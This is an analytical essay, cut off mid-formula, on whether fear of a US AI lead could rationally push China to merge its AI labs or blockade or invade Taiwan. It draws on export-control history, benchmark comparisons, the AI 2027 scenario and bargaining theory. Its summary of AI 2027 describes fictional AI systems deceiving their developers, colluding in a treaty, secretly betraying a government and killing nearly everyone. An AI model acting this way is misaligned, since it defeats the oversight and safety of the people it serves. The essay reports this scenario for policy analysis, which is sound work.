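# Would fear of an American AI lead make it rational for China to merge its AI labs or move on Taiwan?

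## The two moves, the AI lead and Taiwan's place in it

American and Chinese companies build the most capable AI models, and the American companies are ahead. Some forecasts, including the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, suggest that this lead could push China's leaders into drastic action. These forecasts focus on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy or the balance of power on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. If China's leaders believed such AI was near and expected the United States to have it first, they might merge China's AI companies into one state-led project, or use force against Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips.

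In these forecasts, Beijing would fear a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that the country holding it could impose its will on every rival, including nuclear powers. Nobody has shown that AI can provide such an advantage, but the forecasts only require Chinese leaders to think it might.

### What each move could look like

"Lab merger" here means any state-led pooling of what rival AI companies now keep from each other. In its mildest form, the government orders companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI to share their training methods and failed experiments. The government could go further and pool compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI, so that officials decide which company gets scarce chips. The companies might also train a model jointly while staying separate businesses. The most extreme form is a single national project that takes over the companies'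 staff, chips and model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

Beijing could cancel an order on chip allocation fairly quickly, but it would take much longer to rebuild a field of competing companies after dissolving them. Still, no version of a merger involves attacking anyone.

A move on Taiwan could take four main forms:

- In a quarantine, China's coast guard and customs officers control shipping to the island, and Beijing presents this as law enforcement. Cargo ships might have to clear Chinese customs or accept inspection at sea.
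- In a blockade, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, closes Taiwan's ports and airspace.
- China could seize outlying islands. Taiwan governs several small ones far from its main island, and Kinmen lies within sight of the Chinese coast.
- In an invasion, Chinese troops land on the main island and try to take over its government.

These options do not fit neatly on a single scale. Taking Kinmen might harm Beijing less than a long blockade would, but it would not stop Taiwan's chip exports. The options also differ in how easily Beijing could back out. It could end a quarantine by declaring the inspections complete, but it would have no similar way to call off an invasion once troops had landed.

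### What "rational" means here

A step is rational here if, given what China's leaders believe, it serves their own aims better than anything else they could do. Those aims include keeping the Communist Party in power, unifying with Taiwan and growing the economy. An invasion could be rational in this sense and still be a crime and a disaster for almost everyone else.

A step can also be rational given a false belief. If Xi Jinping, China's leader, became convinced that American AI would be able to disarm China's nuclear forces within two years, a blockade of Taiwan might look like the best of his bad options, even if no such AI ever arrived. Whether a step would make sense to someone who held the belief is therefore a separate question from whether the evidence available to Beijing supports that belief.

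Whether either move is rational depends as much on China's alternatives as on its fear of an American lead. A leadership worried about falling behind can also rent chips abroad, copy what it can from American models, spend more on its own chip industry, negotiate, or wait. Even if an American lead would be terrible for Beijing, it doesn't follow that a blockade would help.

### Chips and the export controls

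Companies train AI models on thousands of specialised chips running together in data centres. With more chips, a company can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, calls access to these chips the most important ingredient in developing AI. Anthropic has an interest in making this argument, since it sells models that compete with Chinese ones and campaigns for tighter controls, but it also cites Chinese executives who complain of a chip shortage.

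Few firms that design AI chips also manufacture them. Nvidia, the largest designer, sends its designs to a foundry, a company that runs chip factories ("fabs") for other firms. For the most advanced chips, that foundry is nearly always the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Advanced packaging then joins the processor to its memory to make a finished AI chip, and this step also still happens largely in Taiwan.

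Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips and to the machines that make them. Nearly every stage of chipmaking uses American technology, and Washington uses this to apply its rules to foreign firms, including TSMC. In October 2023 the Commerce Department widened the rules to cover chips that Nvidia had redesigned to fall just under the limits. In December 2024 it also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

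Policy then became less steady. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, and in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. It also halted sales of the H20, a weakened Nvidia chip, to China in April and allowed them again that summer. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese buyers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government.

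Throughout, Chinese companies had ways around the rules. Some involved smuggling. Anthropic points to a case in which federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Companies could also get access legally, because the controls covered selling chips but not renting them remotely. Anthropic cites *Financial Times* reporting that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres.

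In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in third countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. "Super intelligence" is the bureau's label for the chips and doesn't describe what they can do. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". That equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch conversion cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This is far too few to train a leading model. The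 rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to Chinese customers.

The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there, and it tightens the checks that foundries and packaging firms must make on their customers. The rule is not a flat ban on renting. Officials will review licence applications for the data centres case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), so the effect depends on how many they grant.

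### Taiwan's status

Taiwan has its own elected government, army and currency, and the People's Republic of China has never ruled it. The dispute goes back to the Chinese civil war. In 1949 the Communists won on the mainland and founded the People's Republic, and the Nationalist government withdrew to Taiwan. Beijing has claimed the island ever since. The claim is nearly four decades older than the chipmaker TSMC, which opened in 1987.

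The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, published in September 2026, argues that AI has raised Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing, which wants unification whatever the island's economic value. It adds that Chinese regulators are considering a proposal to stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having their advanced chips made at overseas foundries, including TSMC. If Beijing were planning to capture TSMC's output, it would have little reason to stop its own companies from using it.

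This is a good argument against the idea that Beijing wants Taiwan's fabs for itself, but it doesn't address the possibility that Beijing wants to deny them to the United States. If China had learned to live without TSMC, it would have less to lose from a war that shut TSMC down. Fear of an American AI lead is more a reason to deny the fabs to the United States than to seize them, and Beijing could do that without capturing a working fab.

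The United States deliberately leaves unclear whether its forces would defend Taiwan, a policy known as "strategic ambiguity". The aim is to keep Beijing from attacking and Taipei from declaring formal independence. Since 1979 Washington has recognised the government in Beijing and has had no formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan. American law provides for selling Taiwan defensive weapons but does not promise to fight for it. Axios' *Taiwan 2027* notes that President Biden said several times that the United States would defend Taiwan if China invaded, while Trump has not said what he would do. Chinese leaders considering any of the four military options therefore have to guess whether the United States would intervene, which would be the most damaging consequence for them.

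The year 2027 comes up often in this debate because of American intelligence that Xi had told the PLA to be ready by then to invade Taiwan successfully. That instruction does not mean he has decided to invade, and Axios reports that many analysts think he still expects to gain the island peacefully.

### How far ahead the United States is

In late 2026 the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about four to nine months, and seven is a fair central guess. This lead is the time since an American company first released a model as good as China's best current one.

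Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks, or standard test sets, into a single index. Every model at the top of that index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Much of the evidence from 2026 compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. This is a rough proxy for comparing China with America, because Chinese companies made the strongest open-weight models of the year. It may overstate China's lag if Chinese companies keep their best work private, as Anthropic thinks they have begun to do. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag behind closed models of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The four-month lag equals 8 points on the index, which Epoch AI compares to the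 gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The gap looks somewhat larger on hacking skills. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026 that two leading Chinese models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. It had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026, but it used a newer Chinese model and its own index, so its result and AISI's July result do not show a trend. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other skills from its cyber tests.

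The choice of test explains much of the disagreement. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026), while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. CAISI estimates question difficulty and model ability together, and a model's chance of solving a question depends on the difference between the two. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 for ability and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high. CAISI is part of the government of one of the two competitors, but it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and some of the benchmarks were not public.

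Public tests are easier to prepare for, whether on purpose or because the questions leak into training data. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also says that tests could overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting can make a model look worse than it is.

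Moonshot's Kimi K3 received two very different assessments in July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best public American models in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. In tests on 41 software flaws, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the American models did so 20 times on average. Both reports can be right, since a model may be excellent at building web pages and mediocre at long, difficult attacks.

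Percentages cause more confusion. In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese lag at a record low of 3 per cent (The Business Times, *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, 2026). That figure comes from a single benchmark, LiveBench, on which DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4. It does not convert into months, and only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese. By late November the company Artificial Analysis had scored the best public American model at 65 on its own index and the best Chinese one at 47, a gap of 28 per cent.

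Those November scores come from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which suggests the lag could reach nine months. It cites new American releases, a shortage of rented chips and stronger American defences against distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a better one. Part of the change is probably due to Artificial Analysis having altered its method in the preceding weeks. The November rule on renting was only days old, so it could not have had much effect on models already on sale.

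All these figures describe released models, but companies also have models that the public cannot use. Anthropic, for instance, gave its Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026. Beijing may learn something about such models through spying, but it cannot measure the full gap from public rankings.

Beliefs about the gap can differ from the measurements. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large an American lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. She finds that the idea of China catching up persists there despite a year of evaluations showing it behind. She writes about American opinion, but Chinese leaders could make the opposite mistake and overrate the American lead.

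They may also care less about today's gap than about its direction. Anthropic, one of the leading American labs, argues that if Washington stops chip smuggling, offshore renting and distillation, it may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. The company wants that lead in place by 2028, and has said so publicly, where people in Beijing can read it. With a lag of seven months, China can copy or match most of what American companies release before it changes much. A two-year lag would matter more if AI systems were by then speeding up the development of their successors.

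## Scenario forecasts and role-playing games

A merger of China's AI labs and a move on Taiwan both appear in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of a race to advanced AI. Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the team's material to make it more engaging. In the story, AI goes from unreliable office assistants in 2025 to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks) at the end of 2027. Invented companies stand in for real ones, with OpenBrain leading the American industry and DeepCent leading the Chinese.

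The team wrote the story by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and started over many times. In the story, a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all the programming work of an AI company's best engineer but faster and more cheaply, arrives in March 2027. The authors' own median dates for its arrival ranged from 2028 to 2030, though the single year each thought most likely was 2027 or 2028, according to the copy of the project's text that Manuel posted on the Effective Altruism Forum.

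Kokotajlo and colleagues are also less confident about the part of their scenario set after 2026, when AI begins to speed up AI research. The Chinese merger starts in mid-2026, so it falls in the part they trust more. But they base that trust on trends in compute, algorithms and test scores, which are weak evidence of whether Xi would nationalise an industry.

### The merger in *AI 2027*

By mid-2026 in the story, China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute, equivalent to about three million Nvidia H100 chips and twice as much as a year earlier. Just over half of the increase came from Huawei, 30 per cent from smuggling, and the rest from legal imports. China's own chips are about three years behind Taiwan's best, and DeepCent's models are about six months behind OpenBrain's.

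China's leader distrusts software companies and has until now preferred factories. Hawks in the Communist Party warn him that he can no longer ignore the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. He then starts to nationalise AI research.

The merger takes about a year. At first the companies only exchange ideas, because they are busy finishing their own work. By the end of 2026 they share model weights and divide tasks between their data centres, so one site might train a new model while another runs experiments. Eventually the best researchers join a single collective under DeepCent and move into guarded housing at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, next to a giant new data centre.

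In mid-2026, the collective uses almost half of China's AI compute, and over 80 per cent of new chips go to the Tianwan site. Much of the remaining compute runs services such as social-media recommendations or sits in small, scattered clusters. Some companies also resist giving up all their chips.

DeepCent cuts its lag from six months to two by August 2027, but the merger is only part of the reason. In February 2027 China steals the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's newest model, and DeepCent builds on them. The story never shows the merger without the theft, so we can't tell from it how much the merger alone would help.

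The merger improves security. US cyberattacks in retaliation for the theft do no serious damage, because Beijing has already put 40 per cent of its compute at Tianwan and cut the site off from outside networks. But the merger doesn't fix the chip shortage, and in August 2027 DeepCent still works at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly for lack of compute.

The two-month lag is also more dangerous for China than the six-month lag was. By then, AI speeds up OpenBrain's research 25-fold and DeepCent's tenfold. In two months, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress as humans alone would make in about four years.

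The story later branches into two endings. In one, the United States carries out its own merger. The president shuts down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of world compute rises from 20 to 50 per cent, five times DeepCent's share. American cyberattacks then slow DeepCent by 25 per cent and later by 40 per cent, partly because China's single site is a single point of failure.

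Merging its labs would help China catch up only if the United States didn't merge its own in response, because the country with more chips gains more compute from pooling them. This seriously weakens the case for merging.

### Taiwan and war in *AI 2027*

In mid-2026, some Party members bring up blockading or invading Taiwan to cancel the West's advantage in chips. In February 2027, after the theft and the American cyberattacks, China and the United States both reposition forces around the island.

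The pressure on Beijing grows in August 2027. Washington has tightened its export controls and caught the last Chinese spy at OpenBrain. Chinese hawks want action against Taiwan, where TSMC still makes more than 80 per cent of American AI chips. Doves would rather try to steal another model. Beijing also proposes arms control, but American diplomats aren't interested.

In October, OpenBrain and the US government have to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, a model that may be deceiving them. The two endings follow from their choice.

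In the "race" ending, they keep using it. By November DeepCent is three months behind. China's leader fears that the United States could use its AI to overthrow his government, and Chinese safety researchers have convinced him that AI might turn against its makers. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. The American president refuses because he thinks he is winning, but China still doesn't attack. In 2029 the two countries agree to end their arms race, but the agreement is really a bargain between their AIs, and in 2030 the AI that both countries now rely on kills nearly everyone.

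In the "slowdown" ending, the Americans switch to a safer but weaker model and lose their lead. They then merge their AI companies, and Chinese leaders fear that the United States will gain a permanent lead. In December 2027 those leaders, who were already preparing to invade Taiwan, want both countries to slow down, and they consider going to war if Washington refuses. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international regulator but don't reach an agreement.

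Two months later the American president decides to try to win outright. He hopes that China won't fight, or that the two sides can make a deal before a war turns nuclear. In July 2028 the countries' AIs negotiate a treaty, and the Chinese AI secretly betrays its own government. Around 2030 an AI-backed coup removes the Communist Party from power.

China never invades Taiwan in either ending, even though the American lead is growing, diplomacy has failed and a plan for invasion is already under way. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't explain why the hawks lose the argument, so the absence of a war is weak evidence that war would be a mistake. A Chinese hawk could even use the story to argue for attacking, since the Party loses power in one ending and nearly everyone dies in the other.

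But judging by the story's own numbers, a late attack would probably achieve little. World AI compute in the story roughly doubles every year. If American compute grew at the same rate and a blockade immediately cut off all new American chips, starting it in August 2027 would leave the United States with about a fifth less compute that December, when superintelligence arrives, than it would otherwise have had. Starting it in mid-2026 would leave the country with nearly two-thirds less. Both figures overstate the blockade's effect, because some chips come from elsewhere and others would already have left Taiwan.

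An attack would thus work best early, when Beijing has the least reason to launch one. In early 2026, OpenBrain's AI makes its research only 50% faster, so China's leader would have to start a war over a modest advantage, based on a forecast of what it would lead to. If he waited until the danger was obvious, most of the chips that mattered would already be in American data centres.

### How the mid-2026 chapter compares with events

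The story's six-month lag was close to the real lag of about seven months. The chip shortage it described was also real. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans in which Huawei produces 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. In the story, China's share of world compute also falls, from 12 per cent to 10 per cent by August 2027.

The chapter differs from the public record on the merger. In the second half of 2026 Moonshot and DeepSeek were still releasing rival models under their own names. Companies could have secretly taken the first step in the story, when they only exchange ideas, but moving the country's best researchers and most of its new chips to one site would be hard to hide.

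One reason for the difference may be that real Chinese companies could rent chips abroad. The chapter doesn't mention this option and counts only the chips inside China, whether Chinese-made, smuggled or legally imported. As long as Alibaba and ByteDance could train models in Southeast Asia, Beijing had less need to ration chips at home. The American rule of November 2026 threatens that option, so some of the pressure in the mid-2026 chapter may arrive later.

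Diplomacy also went better than in *AI 2027*. American and Chinese leaders discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS (2026)). An agreement to keep talking is far from a treaty, but Beijing had someone to negotiate with more than a year before its overtures fail in the scenario.

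### "War, a deal, or effective surrender"

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the story, concludes from it that the race to superintelligence "will end in war, a deal, or effective surrender". In its view, the leading country will by default build up a decisive technological and military advantage. Other countries will push for an agreement to prevent this, and if they can't get one, they may go to war rather than give in.

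This matters for Taiwan because war looks far more reasonable when the only alternative is surrender. If Beijing believed Washington would never agree to a deal, this argument would leave it with only those two choices. A Chinese leader who accepted the argument might attack even if he thought he would probably lose.

The answer depends mainly on whether a lead becomes a decisive advantage before the other country catches up. In the story it nearly does, because AI speeds up AI research so much. If the speed-up were small, China would keep getting each new capability a few months after the United States. A report by the think tank CNAS allows for this possibility by considering a phase in which both countries have AGI.

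Even within *AI 2027*, the three outcomes are hard to tell apart. The treaty of 2028 looks like a deal to the public in both countries, but it leads to the fall of the Communist Party, so for Beijing it amounts to surrender. In December 2027 neither government wants to look weak or trusts the other to keep its word, so the diplomats choose nothing, and a government could end up surrendering this way without deciding to.

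Countries could also sabotage each other for years without going to war. RAND, an American research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, models the race as a game between the United States and China in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. The model starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated. But each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage.

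The paper then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the chance to strike first, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated rounds is a little surprising, because repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish cheating. Like any such result, it depends on the payoffs the modeller chose. Still, sabotage is a plausible fourth outcome, and *AI 2027* includes months of it. For Beijing, a cyberattack on American data centres would be less risky than a blockade, although it could also start a war.

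Another option is to make falling behind less dangerous. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) attribute the danger of an all-out race to the belief that whoever reaches AGI first will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient. Their inspiration is the Cold War, when both superpowers steadied their nuclear rivalry by building forces that could survive a surprise attack, which made such an attack less tempting.

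The same logic applies to Taiwan and to China's defences. If American AI could continue without TSMC, Beijing would gain less by shutting TSMC down. If China's leaders trusted their nuclear forces and computer networks to survive whatever American AI could do, they would have less to fear from being second and would not need to choose between war and surrender.

### Scenarios that take another path

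In *AI 2027*, China merges its companies and leaves Taiwan alone. *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, a reply on LessWrong, reverses the order. It keeps most of the original's technical assumptions but changes the politics. Its author considers it semi-plausible but not the most likely future.

In this version a trade war causes a depression, and the United States loses most of its supply of Taiwanese chips before any fighting starts. China is short of chips too. It had always planned to take Taiwan, and in late 2026 it invades a year or two ahead of schedule. The United States stays out, partly because it now buys so little from the island. The invasion is quick and mostly successful, but TSMC's engineers destroy their factory so that China can't have it.

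Both countries then start building giant foundries, which will take more than four years. China pools its remaining resources in an all-out attempt to reach AGI first, while the American president limits how many chips OpenBrain can use. By early 2027, DeepCent has a model somewhat better than its best human researcher, and China is stealing most of what American companies discover. By the end of the year, AI progress has become very slow everywhere.

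Beijing does rather well out of this. It doesn't get a working fab, but it gets Taiwan and a slower United States. It does so well because the author made several assumptions in its favour:

- The United States doesn't fight.
- American companies have already lost most of their Taiwanese chips.
- The invasion succeeds quickly.
- No new sanctions or wartime loss of trade cripple China's economy.

If the United States intervened, the result could be completely different. The story also stops at the end of 2027, before the new foundries open, so the race may only be paused. By late November 2026, China had not invaded.

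Fear of American AI plays a smaller part in *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a short LessWrong post. It describes a hypothetical war over Taiwan that joins the wars already under way in Ukraine and Iran. China would act because the United States was busy elsewhere and had moved missile defences from South Korea to the Gulf. The author wonders whether a Chinese victory, together with economic warfare, could burst America's AI bubble and let China's AI industry become the world's best by 2030.

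In this case Beijing attacks because it sees an opportunity, and the damage to American AI is a bonus. Even a Chinese leader with no interest in AGI could therefore decide to invade. The motive would be hard to see from outside. If China attacked in 2027, many people would blame the AI race, though the real cause might be a distracted American military.

Readers of the post disagreed about who would gain. One wanted the *AI 2027* team to revise its compute forecast to account for a war that cut the United States off from Taiwan, because China might then have about as much compute as the United States. Another thought that cyberattacks, damage to power grids and a collapse in trade would hold back both countries.

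Anthropic describes two futures for 2028 that depend mainly on American policy. In one, Washington closes the gaps in its export controls and stops Chinese companies from copying American models, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, Washington does neither, and China catches up or moves ahead. Anthropic's summaries don't include a merger of Chinese AI labs or an attack on Taiwan in either future.

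This is a gap in the argument, because the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants could itself frighten Beijing into something drastic. A policy that looks good if China merely falls behind could look much worse if China responds by blockading Taiwan. Anthropic does say that calling the competition a race wrongly suggests a finish line, after which one side has won for good. That idea makes a blockade tempting, so Chinese leaders would have more reason to be patient if they rejected it too.

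Anthropic and *AI 2027* also differ on how a large American lead would affect diplomacy. Anthropic thinks talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. In *AI 2027*, China becomes more eager for a deal as it falls behind, while the United States becomes less interested. Both could be right that Beijing has more reason to make concessions when it is losing, but Washington might not accept them. If Beijing expected a refusal, a growing American lead would make force more attractive relative to diplomacy.

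### How Chinese-language media retold *AI 2027*

A forecast can frighten Chinese leaders only if its message reaches them. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* reviews nine Chinese-language items, nearly all from the first few days after AI 2027 came out in April 2025. Most had tiny audiences, and several left out China's role in the scenario.

The most prominent was an article that ran within a day of the original on Sina Finance, a large financial site, and The Paper, a state-regulated news outlet. Its timeline kept the American milestones, such as automated programming and the arrival of AGI, but dropped everything about China, including the parts of the story in which China merges its AI companies and considers attacking Taiwan.

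Other items had similar cuts. A Bilibili video used the opening parts of a long interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander but ended before the sections on the race with China and on nationalisation. A post on Tencent News kept the line about China waking up in mid-2026, and its writer joked that the country had woken up ahead of schedule.

The uncut versions had few readers. A blogger named Liu Wei, who may live outside China, covered the merger and the theft of American models but referred to the country by a nickname. A post on the site Juejin even mentioned Taiwan, under a headline that called the whole thing science fiction. The post had 24 views after two weeks.

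The liveliest discussion took place on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, where one thread drew more than 155,000 views. Many commenters thought the story was biased against China. Some dismissed it as semi-science fiction and suspected it was meant to influence American policy. A few wanted Beijing to take a harder line with the United States or to "reunite with Taiwan".

*AI 2027* assumes that Chinese leaders will come to largely share its view of the race. But a Chinese official could read the forecast as American lobbying for tighter chip controls. He might then worry more about Washington's intentions without believing that superintelligence was close. That worry could justify spending more on chips, but it would give him much less reason to start a war before some deadline.

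The study also suggests using censorship as a clue to what Beijing thinks. If the leadership came to see AGI as a national security matter, censors might block foreign forecasts more consistently, control domestic discussion more tightly and promote an official line. In April 2025 anyone in China could open the *AI 2027* website without special software, although one version of the story ends with the fall of the Communist Party.

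That could mean that Beijing didn't yet take the AGI race seriously, or equally that censors saw no need to block an English-language site that few people visited. The cuts in Chinese retellings may have come from nervous writers, cautious editors or officials, and there is no way to tell which from the study. In any case, a week of media coverage in 2025 is poor evidence of what China's leaders believed at the end of 2026.

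### What role-playing games can add

A scenario is usually written by a few people, while a role-playing game lets many people make the decisions. Players take roles such as the American president, China's leader or the head of an AI company. They decide what to do in each round, and an organiser works out the consequences. Kokotajlo's team lists "wargames" among the things that informed its scenario.

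Intelligence Rising is an older game on the same theme. Its players run governments and technology companies that compete to develop transformative AI. In 2024 its organisers published lessons from 43 games played over four years, based on the facilitators' experience. Such lessons can reveal recurring patterns, but they don't reliably show how often governments that fell behind used force.

Even if we knew that exactly half of all losing Chinese teams attacked Taiwan, that rate would be hard to apply to Beijing, because the game's rules might explain most of it. If AI always brings a decisive advantage in the game and the players know it, attacking the side that is ahead may be sensible. China's real leaders don't know whether AI will bring such an advantage. One reader of *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* asked Kokotajlo's team to publish the rules of its exercise, which would help show whether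 the game assumes one.

A player who orders a blockade also doesn't face a collapse in exports, angry generals or the risk of prison if the plan fails. The game ends in hours or days, so a losing player has little reason to wait for a better chance, whereas Beijing can keep its claim to Taiwan for decades. Players also have a reason to choose dramatic moves because they make the game more interesting.

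The results may also depend on who plays. People who join a game about an AI race are probably more likely than most to believe that the race matters. A Western AI researcher playing Xi can only act on their own beliefs about him. Chinese players would know more about the country, but unless they had worked close to the leadership, they would still be guessing how it makes decisions.

Role-playing games are better at finding options than at predicting choices. A team playing China might think of seizing an outlying island, or of offering restraint over Taiwan in exchange for access to chips, when a scenario writer had considered only invasion. Players' restraint is also more informative than their aggression, because they face no personal consequences for attacking. If they repeatedly refused to attack Taiwan anyway, that would be some evidence that attacking looks bad even to people who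 accept the premise of an AI race.

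## When theory says a falling state should strike

The Chinese hawks in *AI 2027* never get the war they want, and the story doesn't explain why. Political scientists have studied arguments like theirs for decades, often starting from a puzzle that James Fearon of Stanford University set out in his 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War". War destroys lives and wealth, so if two governments could foresee how a war would end, both would do better to agree on that result without fighting.

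Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins. Each expects to end up with 30 from a war, so both would prefer any division that leaves each of them with more than 30. Fearon argued that governments sometimes fail to find such a deal partly because they hide their strength and bluff about their resolve. His most relevant explanation here is the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger can't guarantee that it won't use its future strength, so its rival may reject a deal that both would otherwise prefer to war.

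The rival may then launch a preventive attack, which means using force now to stop another state from becoming stronger later. A pre-emptive attack responds to an attack that seems about to happen. In this argument China is the falling power, although it is usually called the rising one, because American AI would be about to pull far ahead. Even if a US president sincerely promised never to use superintelligence against the Communist Party, a later president could break that promise, and by then China might have no way to punish the United States.

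### How large a shift it takes

Most shifts in power don't lead to war. Robert Powell, in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006), worked out how large and fast a shift must be before no deal can hold. In simplified notation, his condition is:

δR₂ − R₁ > S

Here R₁ is what the rising state could secure by fighting today, and R₂ is what it could secure by fighting later. S is the surplus from peace, which equals what a war today would destroy. The factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight governments give to the future. Fighting becomes rational for the falling state when its rival's prospects improve by more than the surplus.

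Suppose again that the prize is worth 100, war would destroy 20 of it, and governments care about the future almost as much as the present. The rising state has a 40 per cent chance of winning today, so the falling state expects 48 from fighting (60 per cent of the remaining 80). If the rising state's chance will grow to 50 per cent, it could later secure 40 by force, and peace could still leave the falling state with as much as 60. If its chance will grow to 90 per cent, it could secure 72. The falling state could then keep at most 28, less than the 48 it expects from war today, so it does better to fight now.

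A more destructive war changes the answer. If fighting destroyed 60 of the 100, the falling state would expect only 24 from a war today, against as much as 64 from peace, even with the same jump to 90 per cent. In this simple version, no change in the odds of winning can make a war worthwhile if it would destroy more than half of what is at stake, and a nuclear war would destroy far more than that.

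But the calculation assumes that a later war would be as destructive as one today. If superintelligence let the United States disarm China at almost no cost to itself, Washington could take nearly everything, and Beijing would be choosing between 24 from fighting now and almost nothing from waiting. The debate therefore depends on whether the American advantage would be decisive. If the United States were only richer or somewhat better armed, Beijing would not have a good enough reason to fight a very destructive war.

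Powell also considered disputes over things that are themselves sources of power, and AI chips are a good example. Washington could sell Beijing more chips to persuade it to hold off. But the chips would strengthen China in the next round of bargaining, and China can't commit itself not to use that strength either.

### Shifts that a rival can't see clearly

In those models the shift in power just happens, but Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, in "Known Unknowns" (2014), treat it as the result of a state's choice to invest in a new source of power. If its rival can see the investment, the two stay at peace. A small shift isn't worth a war to the rival, and if the shift would be large enough to provoke one, fear of an attack deters the state from investing.

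The risk of war arises when the rival can't see whether the first state is investing. That state may then invest in secret, and the rival may attack on suspicion alone. Debs and Monteiro apply this to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which the US government justified by citing weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

American AI companies build their data centres openly. On this theory, if Washington believed that Beijing would blockade Taiwan to stop them, it would have reason to restrain the companies. It mostly hasn't, which suggests that American officials doubt either that the lead will be decisive or that China would fight over it.

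Beijing would find it harder to observe what it most needs to know, such as whether a company's unreleased models are already speeding up the development of their successors. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, writes in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that outward signs alone are unlikely to show whether computing power is serving civilian or military purposes. Satellite photographs of a Texas data centre would show a Chinese analyst how much electricity it uses but little about its purpose.

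Spying could give China some of this information. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS, predicts that China will follow American projects closely because the companies' security probably won't keep it out. The paper also says influential people in China may see the evidence and not believe it, because many of them doubt that today's kind of language model can grow into superintelligence. Good spying would reduce the risk of an attack based on a false alarm, but it wouldn't make sceptical leaders afraid.

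### A threshold for attacking

All this reduces to a plain test. An attack pays only if

(q₀ − q₁) × L > C

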